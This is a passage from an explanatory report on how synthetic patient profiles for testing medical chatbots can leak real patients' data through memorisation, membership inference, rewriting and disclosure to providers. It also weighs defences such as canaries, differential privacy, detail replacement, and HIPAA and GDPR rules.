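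### Models trained on medical text

Some developers use models with extra training on medical text, and these models memorise more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave several such models the first 50 tokens of a text from their training data and let them write up to 500 more. They then counted how often the output matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row (about 22 words).

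| Text | Llama 2 7B, a general model | Medical model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% (Meditron 7B) |
| Full journal articles | 0.18% | 0.25% (Meditron 7B) |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | 0.10% | 15.32% (Me-LLaMA 13B) |

Repeating a guideline is harmless because it contains no patient data, and it may be useful because the exact wording can matter. Of 800 longer matches from Meditron that the team read, 118 were about drugs, 39 about patient care and 28 about biomedical concepts. Another 192 were copies of the same website disclaimer, which taught the model nothing about medicine.

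The hospital notes are more worrying because they are about individual people, even though MIMIC's publishers removed names and other identifiers. Some of the matches are probably standard phrases that doctors at that hospital used for many patients, and the 15.32% figure counts these the same as text from one patient's history. When the team required a match of 50 tokens, the figure fell to 5.41%.

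Later training doesn't reliably erase this material. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions, it still repeated much of the same text, with an overlap of up to 87%. A developer who downloads a medical model and fine-tunes it on harmless text can therefore inherit passages about someone else's patients. Changing the sampling temperature also had little effect on this repetition.

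Data from unusual patients is more likely to end up in synthetic profiles. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. A developer who asks for rare diseases to improve coverage therefore also makes a profile more likely to resemble a real case.

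### Membership inference

A set of profiles can reveal something about a patient without repeating a word of her record. Membership inference means working out from a model or its output whether a given person's record was in the data used. The attacker calculates a score $f(x)$ for the person's record $x$, such as how closely the nearest profile resembles it, and compares the score with a threshold $\gamma$:

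$$\mathcal{A}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>\gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A result of 1 means the attacker believes the record was in the data. With a lower threshold, the attacker identifies more of the records that were in the data but also wrongly flags more that were not.

Suppose a memory clinic gives a model its patients' records as seed data and publishes the resulting profiles. One of the patients is Ruth Ellery, who represents the real woman behind Joan Hale's profile (both women are invented). An insurer knows Ruth's age, medicines and blood test results, but not that she has Alzheimer's disease. If the profiles resemble her record more closely than chance would explain, the insurer can conclude that she was one of the clinic's patients, all of whom have memory problems.

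The harm depends on what the group has in common. If the group is everyone who visited a large hospital, learning that Ruth's record was included would tell the insurer very little. The attacker also needs to know a lot about her in advance, so the people best placed to try are those who already hold some of her data.

### Real records as examples in the prompt

A developer with a few dozen real patient records can paste them into the prompt and ask for more patients like these. Because the records are in the prompt, the model can copy them or change them only slightly.

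Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, measured this on 35 public tables. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and TabPFN v2 (a model built for tables) samples of 32, 64 or 128 real rows, along with summary statistics, and asked for new rows. For comparison, they trained other generators on the same rows, including CTGAN and SMOTE (an older method that blends neighbouring real rows to create new ones). They then ran 13 membership attacks on each set of new rows and kept the result of the most successful one.

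| Generator | AUC of the best attack | Members found when 1% of outsiders are wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |

An attack that only guesses averages an AUC of 0.5, but the best of 13 such attacks will usually score higher by luck, especially on small samples. If the attacks were independent and each test had as many outsiders as members, the best would average about 0.62 with 32 rows and 0.56 with 128. GPT-4o mini's results were 0.617 and 0.563. The real attacks overlap, so luck would raise their best score somewhat less, but these results are still weak evidence that GPT-4o mini leaked anything. Llama's results, 0.713 and 0.625, are harder to explain by luck.

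How much Llama's 18.1% matters to a patient depends on what share of the people the attacker tests are members. If half of them are, the attacker will be right about 95% of the time when it labels someone a member, compared with only about 15% of the time if one in a hundred is.

Rows with rare values leaked most. On the four tables with the worst leakage, the best attack on Llama had an AUC of 0.98 for these rows, compared with 0.81 overall. Those tables describe concrete, ship engines, solar flares and white wine, so the result doesn't measure the risk to patients. But a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may well be exposed in the same way.

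### Copied digits

Two of the same researchers later used a single attack, which avoids the luck involved in picking the best of 13. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model writes a number as a string of digits, so it can copy part of the string. Suppose Ruth's cholesterol is 187.4 and a generated patient's is 787.4. Only one digit differs, but a check that compares values would miss the resemblance because the numbers are 600 apart.

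The attack counts the single-character changes needed to turn one row into another, known as the Levenshtein distance $\ell$. Its score is the distance from a person's row $x$ to the nearest generated row $s$ in the set $S$, with a minus sign so that closer rows score higher:

$$f(x)=-\min_{s\in S}\ell(x,s)$$

With real rows in the prompt, the average AUC was 0.54 for GPT-4o mini, 0.58 for TabPFN and 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, but some runs leaked much more. In the 20 worst of Llama's 315 runs, the attack identified an average of 64% of the members with no false positives. On one table with 128 examples, it identified every row that TabPFN had received. All three models leaked more when they had fewer examples, as Byun and colleagues had also found.

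A developer with only 32 patients of a rare kind therefore has good reason to want synthetic ones, but generating them carries a higher risk of exposing the real patients. *TabPATE* reports that basic membership attacks also worked when a table model used private records in its prompt to make predictions, so generated rows aren't the only source of leakage.

Most patient profiles contain few long strings of digits. Joan's has her age, the years since her diagnosis and a 5 mg dose, so an attack on digits would have few to target. Such attacks matter more for profiles that include pages of test results. Byun and colleagues cite earlier work on prose, in which attackers identified text examples in the prompts of several open models with more than 95% accuracy.

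### Fine-tuning on patients' records

Fine-tuning uses real records to adjust the model's weights instead of putting them in its prompt. To measure how much of this data can be recovered, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 hospital records from Yale New Haven Health. They deliberately left the identifying details in.

When the team later prompted the model with text from the records, its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to staff, since the team's example is a doctor's signature on a report. Some ages may be correct by chance, and the published table has no count from before fine-tuning to show how many.

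When given the first 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row for 28.2% of records. The original model, which had not trained on the records, did so for 7.2%. About a quarter of the matches may therefore be standard wording that a model could predict without having seen the records. With only the first 50 tokens, the rates were 2.3% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original.

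The team also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the real records. They found 30 identifying details that the automatic detection tool had missed. Another 98 details fell outside the standard definition of protected information but were still sensitive, such as a history of alcohol misuse or the fact that a daughter had described the symptoms. Removing names before fine-tuning would leave many of these details in place.

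A developer can't avoid memorisation just by stopping training at the right time. In a related model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Training beyond that made the model less accurate and increased memorisation further.

Ward and colleagues also tried their digit attack on fine-tuned generators. RealTabFormer leaked the most, with the attack's AUC ranging from 0.59 to 0.70 on five tables, including 0.67 on a diabetes table. RealTabFormer has a rule meant to keep generated rows from coming too close to real ones, but the rule compares values and so misses copied digits. For the other fine-tuned language models, the attack's AUC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.59.

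Leakage was generally lower from fine-tuned models than from models given examples in the prompt, but the comparison isn't equal because the fine-tuned models learned from much larger samples. Their leakage grew with the number of rows generated. On one table, the AUC rose by as much as 20 percentage points when RealTabFormer produced ten times as many rows as it had trained on. A developer who fine-tunes a model on 1,000 records and then generates 10,000 profiles gives it more chances to repeat a memorised record.

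The evidence from a working clinical model is milder. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 it had not seen. Their attack used the model's average surprise at each token of the answer:

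$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it, and $T$ is the set of tokens in the answer. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. The average score was 1.96 for training pairs and 2.22 for other pairs, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.54. When the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs as training data, it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs, so with equal numbers of each, 59% of the flagged pairs would be training pairs. Rewording the questions and answers hardly changed the result, so an attacker would not need the exact training text.

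Nemecek and colleagues call this work preliminary, and a better attack might find more. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a fine-tuned model and the original model predict the same text, which shows how much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on that text came from fine-tuning. The attack reached an AUC of 0.775 on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical exam questions. It needs full copies of both models, so it is a greater risk for developers who publish the fine-tuned model than for those who publish only profiles.

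A model that has learned medicine can correctly fill in facts about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. If a record mentions type 2 diabetes and the model adds metformin, the addition may only reflect what doctors commonly prescribe. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents tests designed to separate general medical knowledge from memorisation that threatens privacy.

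### Rewriting one person's story

Suppose Ruth posts this on a forum for people with dementia:

> I'm Ruth Ellery, 74, from Marden Green, where I was the school cook for 31 years. I've got diabetes, and last spring they told me I have early Alzheimer's. On 14 June I took my glipizide twice and passed out while judging the cakes at the village fete, and my daughter was driving the ambulance.

A developer asks a model to turn the post into an anonymous profile:

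> Joan Hale, 74, is a retired school cook with type 2 diabetes and early Alzheimer's disease. Last summer she took her glipizide twice by mistake and fainted while judging a cake competition. Her daughter, an ambulance driver, was on the crew that came.

The profile leaves out the name, the village and the exact date, so a program that searches for such details would find nothing to remove. But anyone who saw Ruth faint at the fete will recognise her and learn that she has Alzheimer's disease, which she may have told only her family and the forum. A stranger could search for the events and find a local news story or the original post, which would lead to everything else she has written under the name she posted with.

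In the pipeline that began with 583 Reddit narratives, the posts mainly supplied particular events, such as Ruth's fall at the fete. If a model keeps these events when it rewrites a post, the person they happened to may still be identifiable.

Yang and colleagues changed their source cases even less. They took 200 published case reports, had a model extract each patient's condition and history, removed any mention of race and inserted a different one. The rest of the clinical description came from a real person. A doctor judged nine of ten sampled conditions to be common, which makes patients harder to identify, but a common condition can still be part of a rare combination of details.

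*Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that medicine names and contextual patterns can survive de-identification and become revealing when someone combines them with outside data. None of these studies measured how often readers recognise the person behind a rewritten profile, so the case for this route rests on simple reasoning. Recognising someone this way requires no technical attack.

### What the model's provider receives

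If the model runs on another company's computers, a developer who includes real patients' records in the prompt discloses them to that company. Deleting the synthetic profiles afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

Byun and colleagues sent their example rows to OpenAI to use GPT-4o mini and to Groq, a company that hosts models, to use Llama 3.3. They could have run Llama, an open model, on their own machines. Their tables were public, so this exposed nobody, but a clinic that did the same with its patients' records would have given them to two companies. The data use agreement for MIMIC records forbids this kind of transfer.

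The harm depends on what the provider does with the prompt. If the provider trains on it, Ruth's record could become part of a later model and appear in profiles that someone else generates. The developer may also send the same details many times, because a patient simulator usually needs the profile again for every reply and a grading model may receive it as the answer key.

### Generating patients without patient records

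Some profiles are made without patient records. Patient-Zero, for example, starts from medical reference works. This removes four of the routes, because there are no records to put in the prompt, fine-tune on, rewrite or send to a provider. Developers sometimes argue that such profiles carry no privacy risk, but the model's maker may have included patients' data in the training text.

A claim that no real patients' data was used also has to cover the model's training data. A developer who asks Me-LLaMA for an invented patient supplies no records, but the model was trained on hospital notes. Reference works can also describe individual cases.

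For a general model, the remaining risk is probably small. The prompt contains no part of a real record to continue, and the newer models recited little or nothing even when given one. Ran and colleagues report that membership attacks on pretraining data do hardly better than guessing in fair tests. Earlier attacks seemed to work because researchers had compared older texts that the model had seen with newer texts that it had not. A program could often tell the two groups apart without using the model.

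A chance resemblance is much less harmful than a leak. Among 10,000 invented patients, some will share their age, illnesses and family circumstances with a real person. If the model made up Joan's profile, a neighbour who notices that she resembles Ruth, a real patient, can't learn Ruth's diagnosis from it, but might wrongly believe that the profile describes Ruth.

The risk is small but not zero, and a developer can't check the profiles against the model's training text because makers of the leading models don't publish it. A developer who rents a finished model also can't plant test secrets in the training data or use differential privacy, since both have to be done by whoever trains the model. The developer can search the web for distinctive sentences from the profiles, which would find a copied case report but not a copied hospital note.

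### Which routes matter most in a chatbot test

In a typical test, the developer uses code to sample patient traits and has a general-purpose language model write a few hundred profiles from them. If the developer supplies no patient data, real patients' details can enter the profiles only through the model's pretraining data. Any real patient material the developer adds becomes another possible source.

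| Route | Chance of exposing a real patient if the developer uses it | Likely harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Low for general models, higher for those trained on hospital notes | Usually low, because most of the text was already public | Direct tests, but few with ordinary requests |
| Examples in the prompt | Moderate, and highest with few examples or rare patients | Reveals membership of a patient group, and sometimes parts of a record | Good measurements, mostly on tables that aren't medical |
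| Fine-tuning | Moderate | Severe if the records include names | Tests on real records, often with part of the record supplied |
| Rewriting | High if distinctive events remain | Severe, because readers can attach a diagnosis to a person they know | Reasoning and examples |
| Sending data to a provider | Certain | Depends on how the provider handles the data | Follows from how the service works |

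Rewriting and disclosure deserve the most attention because neither depends on what a model has memorised or how skilled an attacker is. Even with a model that has memorised none of its training text, a developer can publish Ruth's story in a rewritten profile or send her record to another company.

The privacy risk also depends on how many people can read the profiles. If the profiles stay within a small testing team, only a few strangers can read about people like Ruth. Other researchers need the profiles to check the test, but once the developer puts them online, Ruth's neighbours can read them too.

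## Ways to protect patients' data, their costs and the law

Suppose a memory clinic wants to make 10,000 profiles from its patients' records and put them online. One of the patients is Ruth Ellery, who has told few people that she has Alzheimer's disease. The clinic can search the finished profiles for traces of her record, or generate them with a method that limits how much her record can affect them.

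### Checks on finished profiles

The simplest check is to look for profiles that exactly match a real record. A match proves little when the records are short. If each contains only an age group, a sex and an illness, hundreds of real women share the entry "70 to 74, female, type 2 diabetes", and a generator that has never seen the clinic's records will produce it too. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) adds that finding no matches doesn't establish privacy either. The profile a model wrote from Ruth's forum post was not an exact copy, but her neighbours would recognise her in it.

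Deleting synthetic profiles that match real patients can itself leak information, as *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) warns. If a very large synthetic dataset contains every plausible combination of age and medicines except one, a reader can infer that the missing combination belongs to a real patient.

A broader check measures the distance from each profile to the closest real record, for example by counting the traits that differ:

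$$d(s)=\min_{x\in D}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[s_k\neq x_k]$$

Here $s$ is the profile, $D$ is the set of real records, and the sum counts the traits $k$ on which the profile and a record $x$ disagree. A small distance, like an exact match, does not prove copying, because typical patients resemble one another. The 2021 paper therefore compares each profile's distance to the nearest record the generator used with its distance to the nearest record the clinic withheld. The two sets of records should be the same size. If about 50% of the profiles are then closer to a used record, the generator probably did not copy any patient's record.

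That share is an average, so a small number of copies can leave it almost unchanged. If 100 of the 10,000 profiles are exact copies of real patients and the other 9,900 split evenly, the share is 50.5%. Chance alone often produces a half-point difference in a set of this size.

Distance checks also miss leaks that involve only one trait. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) tested generators that had reproduced values belonging to a single person in the data, and they still passed the distance checks. If one patient at the clinic takes a drug that nobody else takes, a profile that includes the drug but differs from her record in 14 other traits will seem far enough away to be safe. The paper recommends testing with membership inference attacks instead.

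A privacy attack that finds no leak may just be too weak to detect one. *CoRTeC* (2026), which tests a method for releasing tables, checks for this by passing off 900 real training rows as synthetic and running the same attacks on them. A clinic can do the same with its own records. If the attacks miss a leak this obvious, their failure to find one in the synthetic profiles is no evidence that those profiles protect patients' privacy.

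The size of the sample matters too. If a clinician reads 3,000 randomly chosen profiles and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$$

This gives about 0.1%, or ten profiles in the clinic's 10,000. The figure covers only the kind of leak the clinician looked for and could recognise. For example, someone searching for names would miss identifying details such as the cake competition at which Ruth fainted.

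### Planted secrets

A canary is a false secret, such as an invented person's address, that a tester plants in the data before generation. If the address turns up in the profiles, the generator must have copied it, because it exists nowhere else. This avoids the ambiguity of looking for matches or measuring distances between profiles and real records, but only someone who controls the data can plant canaries. A developer who pays to use a finished model can still plant them in a prompt or in fine-tuning data.

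Canaries can also give false reassurance. Testers who attack a model directly usually plant strange, improbable text, which the model memorises easily. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that such canaries work poorly when the tester sees only the synthetic text. This is probably because a model asked for ordinary patients seldom writes anything so odd, even if it has memorised it. A canary that reads like an ordinary patient's history is a better test of what will appear in a profile. With either kind of canary, the result is a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack or a different secret might reveal more.

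### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts an upper limit on what one record can change, whatever attack someone tries. Take a process $M$, such as fine-tuning a model on records and then generating profiles. It satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

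If Ruth's record is in $D$ but not in $D'$, the clinic must be almost as likely to publish any given set of profiles with her record as without it. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

Epsilon is easier to understand as a limit on what an attacker can learn. When $\delta$ is zero, seeing the profiles can multiply the attacker's odds that Ruth's record was in the data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

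$$\frac{P(\text{in}\mid \text{profiles})}{P(\text{out}\mid \text{profiles})}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
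| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At an epsilon of 8, the formula therefore rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows, but only tests can show this. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that behavioural health data released with an epsilon of 10 resisted a membership attack. The researchers tried the attack on eight records, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of people a clinic might treat.

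Developers can fine-tune a language model with differential privacy by using a training method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each record shifts the model's weights. DP-SGD shrinks any record's shift that exceeds a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. The protection covers everything the model writes. With ordinary fine-tuning, leakage can grow as the developer generates more profiles, but with a differentially private model, the limit on leakage stays the same however many profiles the developer generates.

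### Term2Note

Hospital notes are a hard test of this method because they are long and full of specialised terms. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, built a system called Term2Note to write complete discharge notes, the summaries doctors prepare when patients leave hospital. They treated 122,202 notes from the MIMIC-IV hospital collection as private. The notes average about 3,400 tokens.

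Code first splits each note into up to six sections, such as the patient's history, test results and medicines, and extracts a list of medical terms from each, for example "diarrhea, *Clostridium difficile* colitis, vancomycin". These terms can identify a patient. More than half of the notes the team examined contained a term that appeared in no other note, and in sections such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms.

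Term2Note therefore adds noise in two stages. In the first, it converts each list of terms into numbers, adds noise to them, and uses a small model, GPT-2 Large, to turn the noisy numbers back into terms. The new list stays on the same subject but differs in detail. In the second stage, Llama 3.2 1B, which the team fine-tuned with differential privacy, writes the note section by section from the new terms. The system writes several versions and keeps the most predictable one, as measured by another clinical model.

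Wu and colleagues tried epsilons of 2, 5 and 8. They measured fidelity with MAUVE, which compares the meanings of two collections of text and gives 1 for a perfect match. To measure usefulness, they trained a classifier on the synthetic notes and had it predict which of 20 groups of diagnoses applied to real patients. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores as percentages, with the same epsilon for both stages.

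| Training notes | MAUVE | F1, all predictions pooled | F1, average of the 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | – | 57.0 | 30.8 |
| Synthetic, no noise | 0.46 | 49.2 | 21.9 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 8 | 0.37 | 52.3 | 26.5 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 5 | 0.43 | 54.8 | 29.0 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 2 | 0.31 | 51.9 | 23.1 |

Noise can't add medical information, so the apparent gain in usefulness from protection is hard to believe. Differences of a few points may be chance, because the classifier had only 204 notes for training and testing combined. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't fall steadily as protection increases. The table can't show which epsilon is best, but it suggests that even the strictest setting kept much of the notes' value for this task.

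The two-stage design greatly improved fidelity. Standard differentially private fine-tuning of the same Llama model, guided by diagnosis codes, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.02 at an epsilon of 8. Term2Note's score also fell to 0.02 when it wrote each note in one pass instead of section by section.

Doctors found errors that matter more for testing a chatbot, because a profile based on a faulty note would give the scorer a wrong answer key. Two physicians each looked for faults in 20 notes generated with an epsilon of 5. One physician judged 45% free of clinical problems. The faults included conflicting medicines and a note that called omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, an antibiotic.

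For the canary test, the team planted five secrets containing details such as names, addresses and dates of birth, and repeated each one 100 times in the training notes. Three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes without protection, and none did with an epsilon of 8. The team also ranked the secrets by how predictable they were to the model compared with alternatives. They ranked first out of 10,000 without protection and 3,425th with it, which is not far from the middle, where a model that had learned nothing would rank them.

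This is good evidence that the noise prevented memorisation, but five secrets are very few. Even if the protected model leaked 45% of such secrets, a test of five would show no leaks 5% of the time. The formal guarantee of differential privacy also can't explain the result, which depends on how the model behaved in practice. The guarantee protects one record at a time, so the limit for a secret repeated in 100 records is 100 times as loose, an epsilon of 800.

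The same arithmetic applies to people who go into hospital often, because Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers each note rather than each patient. If Ruth has ten notes and the epsilon is 2, the limit for all ten together is 20, which is too high to protect her in practice. A clinic can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, but it then has to add more noise. The guarantee also does not cover the real notes from MIMIC-III, an older collection that the team used as public data to train the first stage.

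Wu and colleagues also checked how far the synthetic notes were from the training notes. On average, the synthetic notes were farther away than unseen real notes, and those from the unprotected model came closest to the pattern of unseen notes. A clinic relying on this check might have published notes from an unprotected model, even though a model of that kind leaked three of the five secrets.

### Whether neighbourhoods reveal who was in the data

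In December 2025, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, reported that synthetic data leaks membership even when the generator uses differential privacy. Their attack draws a large number of synthetic rows, sorts them into clusters of similar rows, and picks the most central row of each cluster. The researchers then measured how often these central rows lay close to a real one:

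$$\text{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[d_i<\tau]$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters, $d_i$ is the distance from the central row of cluster $i$ to the nearest real row, and $\tau$ is the threshold for counting that distance as close. They call the result the attack success rate.

The tests covered six generators on census, banking, telephone-customer and drug-use data, but not on patient records. On the census data, at least half of the central rows from GReaT, a generator based on a language model, had a distance that rounded to zero at four decimal places. The median distance for PATE-GAN, which uses differential privacy, was 0.11.

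A synthetic profile can closely resemble a real patient without violating differential privacy, because the resemblance doesn't show that the patient's record was used. Suppose a clinic has 300 female patients in their seventies with diabetes, including Ruth. Any realistic set of profiles will include a cluster of such women, and the profile at its center may well resemble Ruth. If the clinic removed her record and generated the profiles again, the other 299 records would produce nearly the same cluster. Differential privacy limits how much removing one record can change the profiles. It doesn't require them to be unlike real people, and a generator that avoided any resemblance would be useless because its profiles would be unrealistic.

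Evidence of a membership leak would be that the central rows lay closer to people in the training data than to similar people outside it. The researchers could not make this comparison because they trained every generator on the full dataset. *CoRTeC* made it on the same census data with an epsilon of 2, and found that the rows its generator had used lay slightly farther from the synthetic rows than unseen rows did. A breach of the privacy limit would indicate a software fault, such as a program that reads the highest and lowest ages from the records without adding noise.

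The paper's figures also conflict. Its summary gives PrivBayes, another differentially private generator, a success rate below 10% at a distance of 0.1 on the census data. But its list of distances shows that 90% of the central rows from PrivBayes were within about 0.05 of a real row, so the rate at 0.1 must be at least 90%. The conclusion recommends privacy-preserving training wherever possible, although the abstract stresses that leakage persists under differential privacy. It also advises removing central rows that lie very close to real ones, but the resulting gaps can reveal real people, as they can when exact matches are deleted.

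The attack does illustrate a harm that differential privacy doesn't cover. If the clinic's profiles show that nearly all its patients on a certain combination of medicines have Alzheimer's disease, an insurer who knows Ruth's medicines can guess her diagnosis. The insurer could make the same guess even if Ruth had never attended the clinic, because the pattern comes from the other patients' data. The only way to prevent such guesses is to leave the pattern out of the profiles, but a chatbot test may need it.

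### Why rare patients lose the most

Differential privacy requires the output to stay nearly the same when any one patient's record is removed. This is easy if the patient is one of 1,000 similar patients, because the others still shape the output. If a patient is the only one of her kind, the output must be nearly the same as if the data included no one like her.

A clinic could publish how many patients have each combination of traits, so that a developer can generate profiles in those proportions. A standard method of protecting patients adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ to each count. With an epsilon of 1, that is about 1.4 patients, whatever the size of the group. If the clinic splits the same epsilon equally among 20 such tables, each table gets 0.05 and the standard deviation rises to about 28 patients.

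| Patients in the group | Typical error, one table | Typical error, 20 tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 28% |
| 3 | 47% | 943% |

With 20 tables, the noisy count for the group of three falls below zero about 43% of the time. The developer would have to treat it as zero, which would leave the group out of the profiles. In other runs, the count would be many times too large.

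The same thing happens when a model learns from text. A pattern in thousands of notes produces enough small pushes in the same direction to outweigh the noise, but three notes are too few. The model predicts unusual notes badly, so they tend to produce the largest pushes and lose the most when the method shortens long ones.

The results from Wu and colleagues partly support this. When they used ordinary differentially private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 instead of fine-tuning without noise, the pooled F1 score fell from 53.0 to 48.6 (8%). The average over the 20 groups of diagnoses, which counts rare and common groups equally, fell from 25.5 to 16.4 (36%). But the average was higher, at 20.0, with the stricter epsilon of 2, and Term2Note showed no such fall. Because there were so few test notes, these measurements are weaker evidence than the mathematical argument.

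Setting a quota for a rare group doesn't restore the details that the privacy noise removed. A developer can request 139 profiles for a group with only three real patients, but a private generator has learned hardly anything about those patients and will fill the gaps with typical details. For rare groups, it makes more sense to take the details from medical reference works and from clinicians who treat such patients.

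### Replacing the rare details

A model can also rewrite each record and swap its distinctive details for invented ones. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with other protections, using invented patients so that any leak could come only from the experiment. The team generated 5,000 records with Synthea and added 100 canary patients, each taking a medicine with a made-up name such as "Mabsartinib". Some canaries appeared once and others up to 64 times. The team then fine-tuned two open models on the records and measured the probability each model gave to the made-up medicine.

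Removing names, addresses and telephone numbers hardly helped, because the filter didn't flag medicines as identifying details. Training with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 leaked little, even for canaries with 64 copies, but the models learned less about the records. Prompting a model to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient, and to leave common clinical facts alone, gave the best balance. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, this also worked for canaries with 64 copies.

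Rewriting gives no formal guarantee of privacy. The strongest rewriter ran on OpenAI's servers, so a clinic that used it would have to send OpenAI the records it wanted to protect. The open rewriter in the main comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, can run on a clinic's own machine but protected privacy less well. Five of the paper's six authors list OpenAI as their affiliation.

Rewriting a profile can make it inconsistent. In the published example, the original patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay and takes Mabsartinib. The rewritten patient has a new name, address and date of birth, and takes imatinib, a real cancer drug, but the record still lists no cancer. A chatbot would have good reason to ask about cancer, yet the answer key would list none. Replacing rare details can also reduce the set's diversity if the new values are more common than the old ones.

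A model can only partly check the rewriting. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol score the rewritten records, its privacy scores closely tracked the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the records it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

Developers can further limit the generator's access to patient records. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) derived abstract descriptions of real notes inside a secure environment. These covered structure and writing style but left out patients' details. The generator received a description and a set of diagnosis codes that began with a random draw. In *Socially Grounded Exemplars Improve Synthetic Conversations for Health-Related Social Needs Navigation*, Hussain, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used no patient records. They gave GPT-4o categories from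 a public directory of social services and sample conversations that annotators had written while playing the user. Working without records makes the output somewhat less realistic, but it leaves the clinic with no records to protect.

### HIPAA in the United States

Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining de-identification* that de-identification has a legal purpose as much as a technical one, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. In the United States, HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. A company isn't covered merely because it makes a health chatbot.

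The clinic may therefore send Ruth's record to a model provider only for a purpose the rule permits, and it normally needs a contract that requires the provider to protect the record. A developer who copies her forum post usually falls outside HIPAA, even though the post reveals just as much about her. Other laws, such as state privacy laws, may still apply.

The Privacy Rule has no separate category for synthetic data. A clinic that makes profiles from its records can use either of the rule's two de-identification methods, which are to remove eighteen listed types of identifier or to have an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Removing the listed identifiers works better for tables than for narratives. A program can find names and dates, but the list also covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include the fact that a patient's daughter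 drove the ambulance.

The list also reduces diversity, because it requires the clinic to put everyone aged 90 or over into one group. The expert route is more flexible. An expert could consider membership attacks, canary tests or an epsilon as evidence, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk.

### The GDPR in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of every kind, so it can cover a chatbot developer who copies a forum post. It protects personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Joan Hale's profile is not personal data if a model invents her from a one-line prompt, because it relates to no real person. But if the model creates the profile from Ruth's post and people can recognise Ruth, it is personal data about Ruth, even if it uses a different name.

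A model can also contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from it or obtain the data through queries, taking into account all the means they are reasonably likely to use. A clinic that publishes a model fine-tuned on its records would have to show this, and canary tests and membership attacks are the obvious evidence.

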